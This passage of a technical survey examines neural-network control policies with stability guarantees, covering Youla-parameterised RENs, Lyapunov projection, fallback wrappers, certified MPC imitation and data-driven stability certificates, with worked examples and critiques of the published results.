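| Nonlinear | Partial, noisy | Finite gain | Finite gain |
| Nonlinear | Partial, noisy | Contracting and Lipschitz | Trajectories stay within a "tube" |

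For finite gain, the base controller only needs to give the loop finite gain. In the first two cases, the Youla form also includes every controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz. In the last case, it still includes all of these controllers if the base controller acts on a standard observer's estimate, but it also includes some that do not make the loop contracting.

Barbara and colleagues demonstrate the failure on a plant with one state,

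x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t).

The plant is contracting on its own, so the base controller can be zero. The observer copies the plant without the disturbance, z(t+1) = 0.5|z(t)| + u(t), and the prediction error is e = x − z. The Youla parameter is the memoryless map u = min(2.5 − 5e, 0), which is Lipschitz because its slope never exceeds 5 in magnitude. The disturbance is a constant w = 2. The table shows the closed loop from two starting points.

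| Step | x | z | e | u | x | z | e | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | −5 |
| 2 | −6.75 | −10 | 3.25 | −13.75 | −2.75 | −4 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| 3 | −8.375 | −8.75 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.375 | −1.75 | 1.375 | −4.375 |

If the calculation is continued, the left trajectory ends in a cycle of three values near 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3, while the right one settles near −1.44. The two never converge to each other, although the plant, disturbance and policy are identical.

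The absolute value lets the action influence the prediction error. The error obeys

e(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| − 0.5|z(t)| + 2,

which is 0.5e + 2 when x and z are both positive and −0.5e + 2 when both are negative. The action helps determine those signs, and therefore the next error, to which Q then reacts. This closes a second feedback loop. In a linear plant the action would cancel, as before.

The sensor in this example measures the whole state, but the observer does not use the measurement. An observer that predicted 0.5|y| + u from the latest measurement y would recover w exactly and preserve contraction. If only part of a nonlinear plant's state is measured, such an observer may not be available.

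The state still cannot run away. Since |x| and |z| differ by no more than x and z do, the next error is at most 0.5|e| + 2 in size whatever the action, and it settles within 4. The action then lies between −17.5 and 0, so the state settles within 31. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. The distance between two trajectories with the same inputs is at most

κ αᵗ + γ sup|d|,

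where κ depends on the starting states and d contains the disturbance and the sensor noise. The disturbed trajectory therefore ends up inside a tube around the undisturbed one, with a width proportional to the largest disturbance. The response to signals that the observer knows about, such as a reference path, stays smooth, and without uncertainty the loop is contracting again.

A tube is usually enough for keeping a plant near its target, though it may be wide. In the example, the policy with no added action would let the state settle at 4, well inside the cycle's range. Membership in the class does not guarantee any level of performance, which depends on training.

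### How model error closes the loop again

Suppose that the doubling plant's true coefficient is 2 + δ while the model still uses 2. The prediction error becomes w(t−1) + δx(t−1), so it now depends on the state. With ũ = 5e the loop is

x(t+1) = (0.5 + δ)x(t) + 5δx(t−1) + w(t) + 5w(t−1),

which is stable only for δ between −0.2 and 0.083. An upward error of about 4% in the coefficient is enough to destabilise it, whereas the base controller alone tolerates 25%. The larger the gain of Q, the smaller the error that the loop survives.

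To restore a guarantee, Barbara and colleagues limit the Lipschitz bound of Q and apply the small-gain theorem. The limit depends on the gain from ũ to the prediction error. For δ = 0.05 that gain is 0.05/0.45, or 1/9, so Q may have any gain below 9. If the learned part acted on the state directly, the relevant gain would be that from ũ to x, which is 1/0.45, and the learned part's gain would have to stay below 0.45. Subtracting the prediction therefore allows the learned part a gain 20 times as large under the same proof.

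The gain from ũ to the prediction error usually varies with frequency. Barbara and colleagues therefore place a fixed filter in front of the REN, so that the policy can react strongly at frequencies where model error has little effect but must react less strongly elsewhere.

### Policies that diverge after the training horizon

Barbara and colleagues test the construction in three experiments, all of which compute policy gradients by differentiating through a simulator. In the first, the cost penalises only control effort, and does so heavily above a threshold. Doing nothing minimises this cost but leaves the plant unstable, as with the doubling plant and cost u². The Youla policy reduced the cost well below the base controller's and kept the loop stable, even though the cost did not reward stability.

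The second is Doyle's problem, whose optimal controller can have an arbitrarily small margin. The base controller was optimal for a much weaker disturbance than the real one. Training episodes lasted 100 seconds. The comparison was residual reinforcement learning, in which the same kind of network acts directly on the measurements and adds its output to the base controller's. This method has no stability guarantee.

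Over ten random seeds, the Youla policies converged smoothly to almost the optimal cost. The residual policies never came close to it. Some had a lower cost than the base controller over the 100 seconds of training but diverged when the simulation ran longer. The optimum lies close to the boundary of the set of stabilising controllers, so small weight changes during training could also push a residual policy across that boundary.

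The experiment uses an exact model, so the cost doesn't measure robustness to model error. By Doyle's formula, the continuous-time optimum for these settings becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.003% stronger than modeled. The Youla policies are probably almost as fragile.

The third experiment does include model error. The plant is a linearised cart with a 10-metre pole whose mass ranges from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the observer is designed for 0.2 kg. The base controller's filter is designed for large disturbances, which makes the controller stable over the whole range of masses. Barbara and colleagues then used the small-gain calculation to choose the REN's Lipschitz bound.

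The resulting policy was stable for all masses tested and performed nearly as well as a time-invariant optimal controller that knows the mass. The comparison policy, an LSTM (a common recurrent network) added to the same base controller, did well over most of the range. For a light pole, its trajectory stayed close to the Youla policy's over the training horizon but diverged soon afterwards. LSTMs without a base controller did not train reliably, and the best of them also became unstable in longer simulations. Barbara and colleagues acknowledge that longer episodes and more tuning might have produced stable ones.

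They also removed or replaced parts of their own policy one at a time. With a linear Q, the cost levelled off much higher, which suggests that the nonlinear network learns to adapt to the mass. Removing the filter also raised the cost. Performance fell most when the REN received measurements instead of prediction errors while the small-gain guarantee was kept. The filter settings and Lipschitz bounds they report imply that the Youla version could have about 230 times as much gain as this one at every frequency.

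The guarantee in this experiment covers a linear plant with an unknown but constant mass, so it does not apply once the pole leans far enough for the linearisation to fail.

In *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, Pries and Ryll (2025) added a REN to an established quadrotor controller. The network receives the planned path and the difference between the observed and predicted states, and adjusts the commanded acceleration. In simulation, with the quadrotor 30% heavier than assumed, the average tracking error was 0.62 m and none of 30 flights crashed. The base controller alone had an average error of 0.89 m and crashed in 7% of flights. The network also reduced the tracking error of a real quadrotor in strong wind.

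Under a sideways force of 15 N, about twice the vehicle's weight, 3% of the simulated flights with the network still crashed. The stability proof does not rule out these crashes because it assumes an exact model and a base controller that makes the whole loop contract, whereas the simulated quadrotor had limited thrust and air drag that the model omitted. Pries and Ryll point out that when the model is wrong, the network's action feeds back into its own input, and stability then requires a Lipschitz bound on the network.

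### Starting from a linear base controller

A base controller that works from every starting state is rare for a complicated robot. Engineers more often have a linear rule u = Kx that stabilises the plant near its equilibrium. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, builds a policy class on such a rule for plants of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

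The policy runs a second state z with

dz/dt = f(x) + g(x)u − s(x − z),

where s is a function for which the system dh/dt = s(h) is itself stable. Subtracting the two equations shows that the difference h = x − z obeys exactly this system, so the action again has no effect on it. The policy applies Kz plus the output of a stable network driven by h. Every such policy makes the loop exponentially stable near the equilibrium. Conversely, every policy with memory that does so can take this form, provided that its equations are smooth enough.

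The guarantee is only local. A region of attraction exists, but the construction does not give its size, and training could make it very small. The policy also needs exact knowledge of the functions f and g and a measurement of the full state. Furieri leaves model uncertainty to future work.

In a test with five random seeds, a cart had to carry an upright pendulum past two obstacles. The new policy reached a lower cost than the base controller combined with an ordinary network, and that combination became unstable with one seed. Adding an LSTM to the base controller eventually led to a similar cost, but without a stability guarantee.

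### Magnitude and direction

Policies that react only to reconstructed disturbances have a practical drawback. Even a simple rule such as u = Kx is hard for them to learn, because the network has to work out from all past disturbances where the state must be now. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, let the policy use the state directly by splitting the action into a magnitude and a direction:

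u(t) = |M(ŵ)(t) + a(t)| · D(t), with |D(t)| ≤ 1.

M is a stable network that receives the reconstructed disturbances ŵ, and a(t) is a signal that depends on the starting state and has finite total size. D can be any neural network that takes the current and past states as input and whose output has size at most 1, so the action is never larger than the magnitude term. If the plant is stable, or a base controller has stabilised it, a bounded or fading action produces a bounded or fading response.

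If the model is wrong, ŵ depends on the action, and M needs a gain limit. Furieri and colleagues prove stability under the condition

gain(M) < 1 / [gain(Δ) · (gain(plant) + 1)],

where Δ is the difference between the real plant and the model, and "plant" includes the base controller. For the doubling plant with δ = 0.05, Δ has a gain of 0.05 and the stabilised plant a gain of 2.2, so M may have a gain of up to 6.2. The earlier small-gain calculation allowed 9. The general condition is stricter because it also covers model errors that depend on the action.

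Without a model, M must be dropped, which leaves u(t) = |a(t)| · D(t). This policy is stable for any stable plant, even if the engineer is wrong about the plant's dynamics. However, if the guarantee concerns signals of finite energy, a(t) must decay to zero. The learned action decays with it, leaving only the base controller to respond to later disturbances.

Furieri and colleagues tested both versions on two simulated vehicles that had to pass through a narrow corridor without colliding. They trained the policies with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and then swapped the vehicles' starting areas. After the swap, both versions did about as well as an ordinary neural policy and clearly better than a policy that reacted only to disturbances. The version with a model learned faster.

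### Changing the policy while it runs

All of these guarantees assume that the weights stay fixed once the policy is running. Switching between stabilising policies can destabilise the loop, so Saccani and colleagues derive a rule for when an update is safe. The rule applies to policies that react to reconstructed disturbances.

At an update, the new network starts with an empty memory and treats the current state as if it were a disturbance that had just arrived. Until the next update, that state can contribute at most

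gain(plant) · (gain(M) + 1) · |x|

to the size of the trajectory, where M is the new network. Each update therefore adds a possible transient, and infinitely many of them could add up without limit. To prevent this, Saccani and colleagues give update number i a budget rᵢ and allow it only if the expression above is at most rᵢ. The budgets must have a finite total in the same sense as the signals, so for signals of finite energy the sum of their squares must be finite.

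Suppose the stabilised plant has a gain of 2 and the budget is 1. When the state is 0.1, the new network may have a gain of up to 1/(2 · 0.1) − 1 = 4. When the state is 0.5 or more, no update that has any effect is allowed, and the old policy continues. An engineer can try updates at fixed times and compute the permitted gain from the current state, or fix the gain and wait until the state is small enough to allow it.

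In one simulated task, two robots had to pass through a narrow valley and tried to update their policy every two time steps. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35% lower than with a policy trained once beforehand, and 40% lower when sudden pushes hit them. In a second task with moving obstacles, each update used only 100 passes of gradient descent, and the cost was again lower than with a policy trained beforehand.

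A persistent disturbance is harder to accommodate. Budgets with finite total energy must shrink towards zero, while a steady wind keeps the state away from zero, so eventually no useful update satisfies the rule. In the obstacle task, Saccani and colleagues assumed that the disturbance stopped after the 300 simulated steps. They also prove input-to-state stability (ISS) for updates at fixed times, with budgets that shrink only to a multiple of the largest disturbance, so the designer needs to know how large that disturbance will be. They assume an exact model in their theorems and leave robustness to model error for future work.

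### What the designer has to know

| Policy class | Existing controller | Model and measurements | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youla with REN | Must stabilise the plant over the whole operating range | Exact model; a contracting observer if sensors miss part of the state | Needs a bound on the gain from added action to prediction error |
| Furieri's local class | Linear rule that works near the equilibrium | Exact model and whole state | No guarantee yet |
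| Magnitude and direction | Needed unless the plant is stable on its own | Exact model and whole state; no model if M is left out | Needs bounds on the gains of the plant and the model error |
| Online updates | Needed unless the plant is stable on its own | Exact model, whole state and a bound on the plant's gain | No guarantee yet |

Actuator limits can invalidate the entry for the existing controller. If the doubling plant's action cannot exceed 1 in size, no policy can bring the state back once its size exceeds 1. A learned action that is bounded but large can push the state past that point, so the existing controller no longer keeps the loop stable for every policy in the class. For a plant that is stable on its own, clipping is harmless as long as the observer receives the clipped action. An upright pendulum with a limited motor, like the doubling plant, is unstable without control,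 so a stability proof for it still has to establish a region of attraction and a limit on the learned action.

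## Guarantees taken over from a trusted controller

A Youla policy adds a learned signal to a base controller that already stabilises the plant. A trusted controller can also correct the network's actions, replace the network when it makes no progress, or train it. The proof for the trusted controller then extends to the loop with the network, under the same assumptions about the plant and disturbances.

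### Projection onto stabilising actions

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, take a Lyapunov function from a classical robust controller and correct every network action that would stop it from falling fast enough. Their plants have the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw, with |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|.

The engineer knows the matrices but nothing about w beyond the bound. Since w may depend on the state and action in any way, it can represent model error as well as an outside force. The method has three steps:

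1. Before training, a linear matrix inequality yields a linear rule u = Kx and a function V = xᵀPx that falls at a rate of at least αV for every admissible w.
2. At each state, the network proposes an action.
3. A projection replaces the proposal with the nearest action that satisfies

2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2|GᵀPx| |Cx + Du| ≤ −α xᵀPx.

The left side is dV/dt under the worst admissible w. The action Kx always satisfies the condition, so there is always at least one allowed action. If D = 0, the condition is a single linear inequality in u, and one ReLU computes the projection. Otherwise, computing the projection requires solving a small convex optimisation problem at every step. The projection is differentiable in both cases, so standard RL algorithms can train the network through it.

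For the plant dx/dt = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and α = 1, the condition reduces to xu ≤ −2x². A proposal of u = −3x passes unchanged, while u = −1.2x is corrected to −2x. If −1.2x were applied uncorrected, w = 0.5x would give dx/dt = 0.3x and the state would grow.

Every projected policy decreases the same V, so the network's weights can change at any time without causing the switching problem that Saccani and colleagues describe. The loop therefore stays stable during training too.

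Donti and colleagues simulated two randomly generated plants (five states and three actions each), a pole on a cart, a planar quadrotor and a microgrid (a small local power network). They trained networks with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, under ordinary disturbances. They then tested each controller against a disturbance computed to do it the most damage within the bound. The table gives average quadratic costs over 50 episodes.

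| Plant | PPO | Robust linear rule | Projected PPO | PPO, worst case | Robust linear rule, worst case | Projected PPO, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, D = 0 | 21 | 253 | 33 | unstable | 1,009 | 2,321 |
| Random, D ≠ 0 | 82 | 199 | 80 | unstable | 1,900 | 1,669 |
| Pole on a cart | 7.2 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 172 | 42 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 138 | 65 | 27 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 | unstable | 0.99 | 8.9 |

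Unprojected PPO became unstable on three plants, and on the other two its worst-case cost was five to ten times that of the projected policy. An ordinary linear-quadratic controller, designed without regard to w, became unstable on all five plants. A network trained against an adversary still became unstable on the two random plants.

Under ordinary disturbances, the projection raised PPO's cost by 57% on the first random plant, 17% on the cart and 8% on the quadrotor, and hardly changed it on the others. When Donti and colleagues instead trained the network by gradient descent through a known model, the projection raised the cost more than fourfold on both random plants and the quadrotor. The guarantee covers only stability, not cost, and on the microgrid the projected policy's worst-case cost was nine times that of the linear rule.

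The theorem assumes continuous time, exact measurement of the state and no limit on the action. In the one-state example, the policy u = −50x satisfies its conditions, but if a digital controller applied this policy and held each action for 0.05 seconds, the state would overshoot and diverge.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) constrains the weights during training, so the finished network needs no correction while it runs. At each step, V must fall by at least a fraction 1 − γ of a specified margin. A γ near 1 gives training more freedom but requires a smaller decrease in V, which leaves less to absorb disturbances. The stability proof needs this condition to hold at every state in the region, so if training enforces it only at sampled states, the proof needs a further argument for the states in between.

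### A fallback that eventually takes over

Projection needs a Lyapunov function and a model. *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues, 2020) also starts from a known Lyapunov function, but makes the learned critic decrease along the trajectory. The algorithm solves a constrained optimisation problem at every time step, and the proof assumes that each problem has a solution and that there are no disturbances.

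Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, replace the optimisation with a switch between a trained policy and a fallback controller. Their critic estimates future reward, so progress means a rising value. The wrapper stores a reference value, initially the critic's value at the starting state. At each step it does one of the following:

- If the critic's value exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the reference rises to the new value.
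- Otherwise, the learned policy still acts with probability p λᵗ, where λ < 1.
- In all other cases, the fallback acts.

The proof counts how often the learned policy can act. If the critic has an upper bound, the reference can rise only finitely often. For example, with a maximum of 0, a starting value of −100 and a minimum increase of ν = 0.01, it can rise at most 10,000 times. The probabilities p λᵗ have a finite sum, so the random route also lets the learned policy act only finitely often, with probability 1. After some finite time, the fallback therefore acts alone.

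If the fallback makes the distance to a goal set converge to zero with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, then by the theorem the wrapped policy does so with at least the same probability. The theorem also assumes that the next state is bounded for any given state and action, which excludes Gaussian noise. A learned critic's output may have no maximum, so Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, clip it at a value that no real return can exceed.

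If the fallback converges with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, as assumed, then it converges with probability 1. The fallback's rule does not change with time, so the chance of eventual convergence never drops below 1 − ε along any trajectory. By Lévy's zero-one law, that chance must tend to 1 on trajectories that converge and to 0 on those that don't. It cannot tend to 0, so the trajectories converge with probability 1. The assumption therefore excludes any controller that fails from some states, which rules out every fallback for the doubling plant with a limited action.

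The theorem gives no arrival time and no limit on how far the state strays first. Bolychev and colleagues also state such bounds with probability 1 − ε, but their argument applies that probability to one uninterrupted run of the fallback, while the learned policy may interrupt it many times. Malaniya and colleagues count the interruptions. They assume a known rate at which the fallback reduces the average distance to the goal, and restrict where the learned policy may act. The average distance under the wrapper then never exceeds a computable constant Δ, and the probability of straying beyond a distance R within T steps is at most

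(T + 1)Δ/R.

For R = 100Δ, this bound reaches 1 after 99 steps and says nothing about longer runs.

Bolychev and colleagues tested the 2025 version on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with 30 trials per setting. With p = 0, every trial reached the goal and the reward was higher than with the fallback alone, but p = 0.5 and p = 0.95 gave higher rewards once the learned policy had trained for a while. When the learned policy was weak, trials at these two settings sometimes missed the goal, which Bolychev and colleagues attribute to episodes shorter than the theory requires.

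The pendulum experiments use λ = 0.9999, so for p = 0.95 the probability of a random acceptance is still 93% at the end of a ten-second episode. It takes about 38 minutes to fall to 1%. The good results in this setting are therefore mostly evidence about the learned policy, since the guarantee depends on what happens much later.

The reference value never resets, so the learned policy contributes only a finite number of actions. A plant that runs for months therefore ends up with the fallback's performance, whatever the settings. Malaniya and colleagues point out that the wrapper also does not prevent collisions or other constraint violations on the way to the goal.

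### Imitating a robust predictive controller

A model predictive controller (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long for a fast plant. A neural network that imitates the controller is faster but makes errors. Detailleur and colleagues checked such a network after training. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) instead design the original controller to tolerate the network's errors before training the network.

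Let ε be the largest permitted difference between the network's action and the MPC's. If a change in the action changes the next state by at most Lᵤ times as much, the imitation error acts like a disturbance on the state of size at most Lᵤε. The MPC plans with an exact model but keeps its predictions away from the limits on the state. For the prediction n steps ahead, the distance is

(Lₓⁿ − 1)/(Lₓ − 1) · (Lᵤε + ε_ν),

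where Lₓ bounds how much one step can magnify a difference between states, and ε_ν allows for outside disturbances. No algorithm can decide stability for every MPC, but a suitable cost and constraint on the final prediction make this one input-to-state stable (ISS) by design. A network that stays within ε inherits that property.

The remaining task is to certify ε. Suppose the network's error is at most ε_D at every training point, and the actions of the MPC and the network change with the state at rates of at most L_MPC and L_NN. At a distance δ from a training point, the error is then at most

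ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) δ.

Training points no farther than δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN) from every state therefore keep the error below ε.

The main example is a simulated chemical reactor whose states are four concentrations. The action is the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1 and 1.5 mol/L, and ε is 0.05, a tenth of that range. With ε_D = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, the spacing δ is 0.006. Covering the operating region takes 6.4 million points, and the MPC has to solve its problem at each one. At an average of 20.7 milliseconds per point, this takes about 37 hours on one processor thread. A fifth state with a similar range would multiply the number of points by roughly 67 and raise the time to over 100 days.

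The network has three layers of 32 neurons. In 100 simulated runs with 16,000 actions in total, its largest error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the permitted error, and no run violated a constraint. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per action, and the MPC took 35 times as long. The reactor doesn't need this speed, because its controller acts only every 30 seconds. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, the controller acts every 50 milliseconds. The MPC took 42 milliseconds on average and up to 214, while the network took at most 2 milliseconds.

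The safeguard narrows the permitted operating range. For the drone, the margin at the end of the horizon reduces the range of altitudes by 31% and the range of velocities by 37%. For the reactor, the same formula gives a reduction of about 25% in the range of each concentration.

The certificate for the reactor is not a complete proof. Alsmeier and colleagues enforce L_NN rigorously, but they estimate L_MPC from slopes at 10,000 points and could miss a steeper slope elsewhere. An MPC's action can also jump or bend sharply where different constraints become active. The theorem therefore requires a training point in the same smooth region as each state, which close spacing alone does not ensure. It also assumes independent random noise with a continuous distribution, so that trajectories avoid the borders between regions with probability 1. The small errors in simulation suggest these gaps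 did no harm in the runs tested.

### Learning from demonstrations alone

Alsmeier and colleagues know the plant and can query the MPC at any state. An earlier ISS-style bound requires neither. In Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, the learner sees only recorded states and actions of an optimal expert, and the finished policy receives measurements with noise of size up to ζ. Training limits the policy's slope to α. If ε is the largest imitation error in a ball of radius r, noise and imitation together disturb the action by at most αζ + ε. The learned policy keeps the state in the ball if

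αζ + ε ≤ (1 − q) r/Lᵤ,

where q < 1 is a decay factor derived from the expert's optimal cost. The trajectory then ends up within Lᵤ(αζ + ε)/(1 − q) of the expert's.

Imitation error and noise count against the same limit. For the doubling plant with the expert u = −1.5x, where q = 0.5, Lᵤ = 1 and r = 1, a perfect imitation tolerates noise up to 0.33, while one with an error of 0.2 tolerates noise only up to 0.2.

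A smaller α reduces the effect of noise but can prevent the policy from matching the expert. Al Makdah and colleagues show this on a four-state vehicle whose expert has a slope of 0.51. With α = 1, the network copied the expert exactly without noise but lost accuracy with it. With α = 0.1, the network tracked less accurately without noise, but noise hardly affected it.

They bound the error between data points with almost the same formula as Alsmeier and colleagues. But their data come from random starting states, so they can only bound the probability that the imitation error is small enough. The guarantee also depends on a worst-case error over the whole ball, while ordinary training measures the average error at states the expert visited.

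Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider plants that are exponentially stable both without control and with the expert. They prove that for some of these plants, any smooth deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations has a larger error in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert that would destabilise the other plant. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two cases apart, so a learner that fits the demonstrations destabilises one of the plants. Applying no action would be stable on both, but it would not imitate either expert.

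A learned policy can be unstable even when the expert it imitates is robust. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that if the learned policy destabilises the loop, its errors grow exponentially and exceed any disturbance the expert could absorb. The input-to-state stability (ISS) argument applies only if a separate proof shows that the error stays small along the learned policy's own trajectory.

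Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the exponential growth, even on some plants that are unstable without control. This is consistent with the earlier bound, whose demonstrations start from all over the ball. Knowing the dynamics can also help, as can policies that commit to several actions at once. In practice, demonstrations often lack the necessary variety. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examined robot policies trained on expert demonstrations in three collections of manipulation tasks and could confidently label only a few of the tested moments as stable in closed loop. It recommends training on perturbed states and the actions that recover from them.

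### Disturbances outside the design set

The bound in the projection method, |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|, is zero when the state and action are zero, so a steady wind on a plant at rest already violates it. The required decay rate α provides some reserve. If an additional force d acts on the state, V satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −αV + 2√V √(dᵀPd),

and √V settles within 2/α times the largest value of √(dᵀPd). In the one-state example, a constant force therefore moves the state by at most 2|d|. A larger α increases the reserve but leaves the network fewer actions to choose from. For the cart and the quadrotor, the bound on w covers linearisation error only within a box around the equilibrium, so a force that pushes the state out of the box invalidates the proof.

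The fallback wrapper guarantees that the fallback eventually takes over under any disturbance, because the proof depends only on the number of actions the learned policy takes. Whether the plant then reaches the goal depends on the fallback. If an engineer proved that the fallback converges in winds up to 5 m/s, the wrapper does not guarantee that the plant reaches the goal at 6 m/s. Even at 5 m/s, the fallback must be able to reach and hold the goal set in that wind.

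The imitated MPC has a fixed allowance for imitation error and outside disturbances combined, and in the examples most of it goes to imitation error: 0.0025 of the 0.0035 mol/L allowed per step in the reactor, and over 99% in the drone. Certifying a smaller imitation error would leave more room for disturbances, but halving ε − ε_D halves the spacing δ between training points, which requires 16 times as many points for a system with four states. If a disturbance pushes the state outside the region where the MPC's problem has a solution, the solver reports a failure and an engineer can program a response. The network still outputs an action there, without any training data to support it, so the engineer has to add a separate check that the state is inside the certified region.

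## Guarantees drawn from data when the dynamics are unknown

Most of the proofs so far start from equations for the plant or from a controller already proved stable. For a worn robot or a poorly understood chemical process, an engineer may have only recorded trajectories. Statistical methods can then bound how often the loop fails under the recorded conditions. Proving stability requires a further assumption, such as which terms the plant's equations contain or how much noise the data can contain.

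### What clean trials prove

Suppose an engineer runs the loop n times, independently and from random starting states, and it never fails. If the failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% at about p = 3/n, so 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%.

A failure rate of 0.03% can still matter, because a robot started 1,000 times would have a 26% chance of failing at least once. The states that lead to failure may also lie close together. With six state variables, 0.03% of a box's volume is a smaller box about a quarter as wide as the original in every direction.

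Successive states of a trajectory depend on each other, so a single run of 10,000 steps counts as only one trial. Trials that the engineer used for training or for choosing between policies don't count. A trial also detects only failures that appear before it ends, so it may miss a deviation that grows slowly.

The bound holds only for the distribution of initial states and disturbances that the engineer sampled. If no condition is more than ten times as common in operation as in the trials, the failure rate is at most ten times the original bound, or 0.3%. Trials with winds only up to 5 m/s give no bound for winds of 6 m/s.

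### Lyapunov functions fitted to samples

Instead of counting failures, one can check whether a function V falls at sampled states, as Long and colleagues did for trained policies. The 3/n bound then limits the share of states at which V rises, but even a tiny share can be fatal. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (2018) gives an example in which V falls at almost every state while almost every trajectory diverges. The loop

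x₁(t+1) = 1.01x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.1x₂(t)

behaves this way with V = 10⁻⁶x₁² + x₂². On the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1, V rises only in a thin strip around the x₁ axis that covers 0.007% of the area. A check at 10,000 random states has about an even chance of missing it. But x₂ shrinks so fast that a typical trajectory enters the strip within about four steps, and from then on x₁ grows by 1% per step without limit.

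Judging whole trajectories avoids this mistake, at least for the length of the recording. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) fits V so that it decreases with some margin along all n recorded trajectories. The theorem bounds the probability that V fails to decrease at some point on a new trajectory from the same distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters in V. The bound grows with k because V is chosen using the same data, and a function with many parameters can fit n trajectories by chance. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) builds on this result and also judges each trajectory by its worst moment.

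To cover the states between samples, a proof needs a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to another. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) uses such a limit for a system whose equations are hidden, and takes new samples where the proof has gaps. A few thousand samples were enough for small regions in two and three dimensions, but the number grows rapidly with the dimension and the size of the region. The method also requires starting the system in any chosen state, which can be difficult on real hardware. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) instead requires the estimated decrease in V to exceed explicit bounds on the estimation errors. Its theorem assumes a fixed policy, so it does not apply during learning.

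### A finite-sample stability theorem

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, aim to establish stability from one averaged inequality and no model. They consider mean square stability, which means that the average of |s(t)|² over the loop's randomness tends to zero from every starting state within some distance of the target. Let c(s) be |s|² clipped at a maximum C, and let L be a function between α₁c and α₂c. The engineer records M trajectories of T steps and tests whether

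average of [L(s(t+1)) − L(s(t)) + α₃c(s(t))] ≤ −ε

for some positive α₃ and ε. The average runs over all steps of all trajectories, so L may rise at individual states.

Two errors separate this average from the long-run average that the underlying stability theorem needs. The recordings are finite, so Han and colleagues assume that the distribution of states approaches a stationary one at a known rate, described by a number γ between 0 and 1. The error is then at most 2b₁T^(γ−1), where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C. There are also only M independent trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, covers that error. According to the theorem, the loop is mean square stable with a probability of at least

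1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂]²), with b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C,

provided that T^(1−γ) ≥ b₁/ε. More trajectories and longer ones would both raise this probability.

However, no data set can satisfy all the theorem's conditions, so the theorem never applies. Along a trajectory, all the L terms cancel except the first and last, which leaves [L(end) − L(start)]/T. Since L lies between 0 and α₂C, the tested average cannot be below −α₂C/T, so ε can be at most α₂C/T. But the condition on the length requires ε to be at least b₁T^γ/T, which is larger.

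The paper's experiment used far less data than the guarantee requires. It set C = 1,000, α₃ = 0.005 and ε = 0.0001, and L contains the term 0.01c, so α₂ is at least 0.01. With these values, the length condition requires at least 150,000 steps per trajectory, but the experiment used 250. Even with unlimited length, the formula gives the 20 trajectories a probability of less than one in a billion. Reaching 95% would take about 94 billion trajectories.

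The statistical tools can support a weaker claim, a bound on the long-run average deviation. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expected value of c over the recorded period by its measured average plus C√(1.5/M). For C = 1,000 and M = 20, this allowance is 274, which is too large to be useful for a pole on a cart. Clipping c at 1 and using 15,000 trajectories reduces it to 0.01. A further allowance for the finite length of the recordings extends the bound to the long-run average. The bound cannot prove convergence to zero, because no finite amount of data is enough to distinguish an average of zero from a very small one.

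The theorem also motivates an algorithm, L-REINFORCE. The classic REINFORCE method makes an action more likely if low costs follow it. L-REINFORCE also counts the value of L at the end of the recorded trajectory, as a stand-in for later costs. A second network learns L from estimates of future cost. In simulation, a cart carrying an upright pole started up to 1 m from its target. The example trajectories settled near the target under L-REINFORCE, while under REINFORCE the cart did not settle and the pole kept swinging. Han and colleagues did not add disturbances or change the plant.

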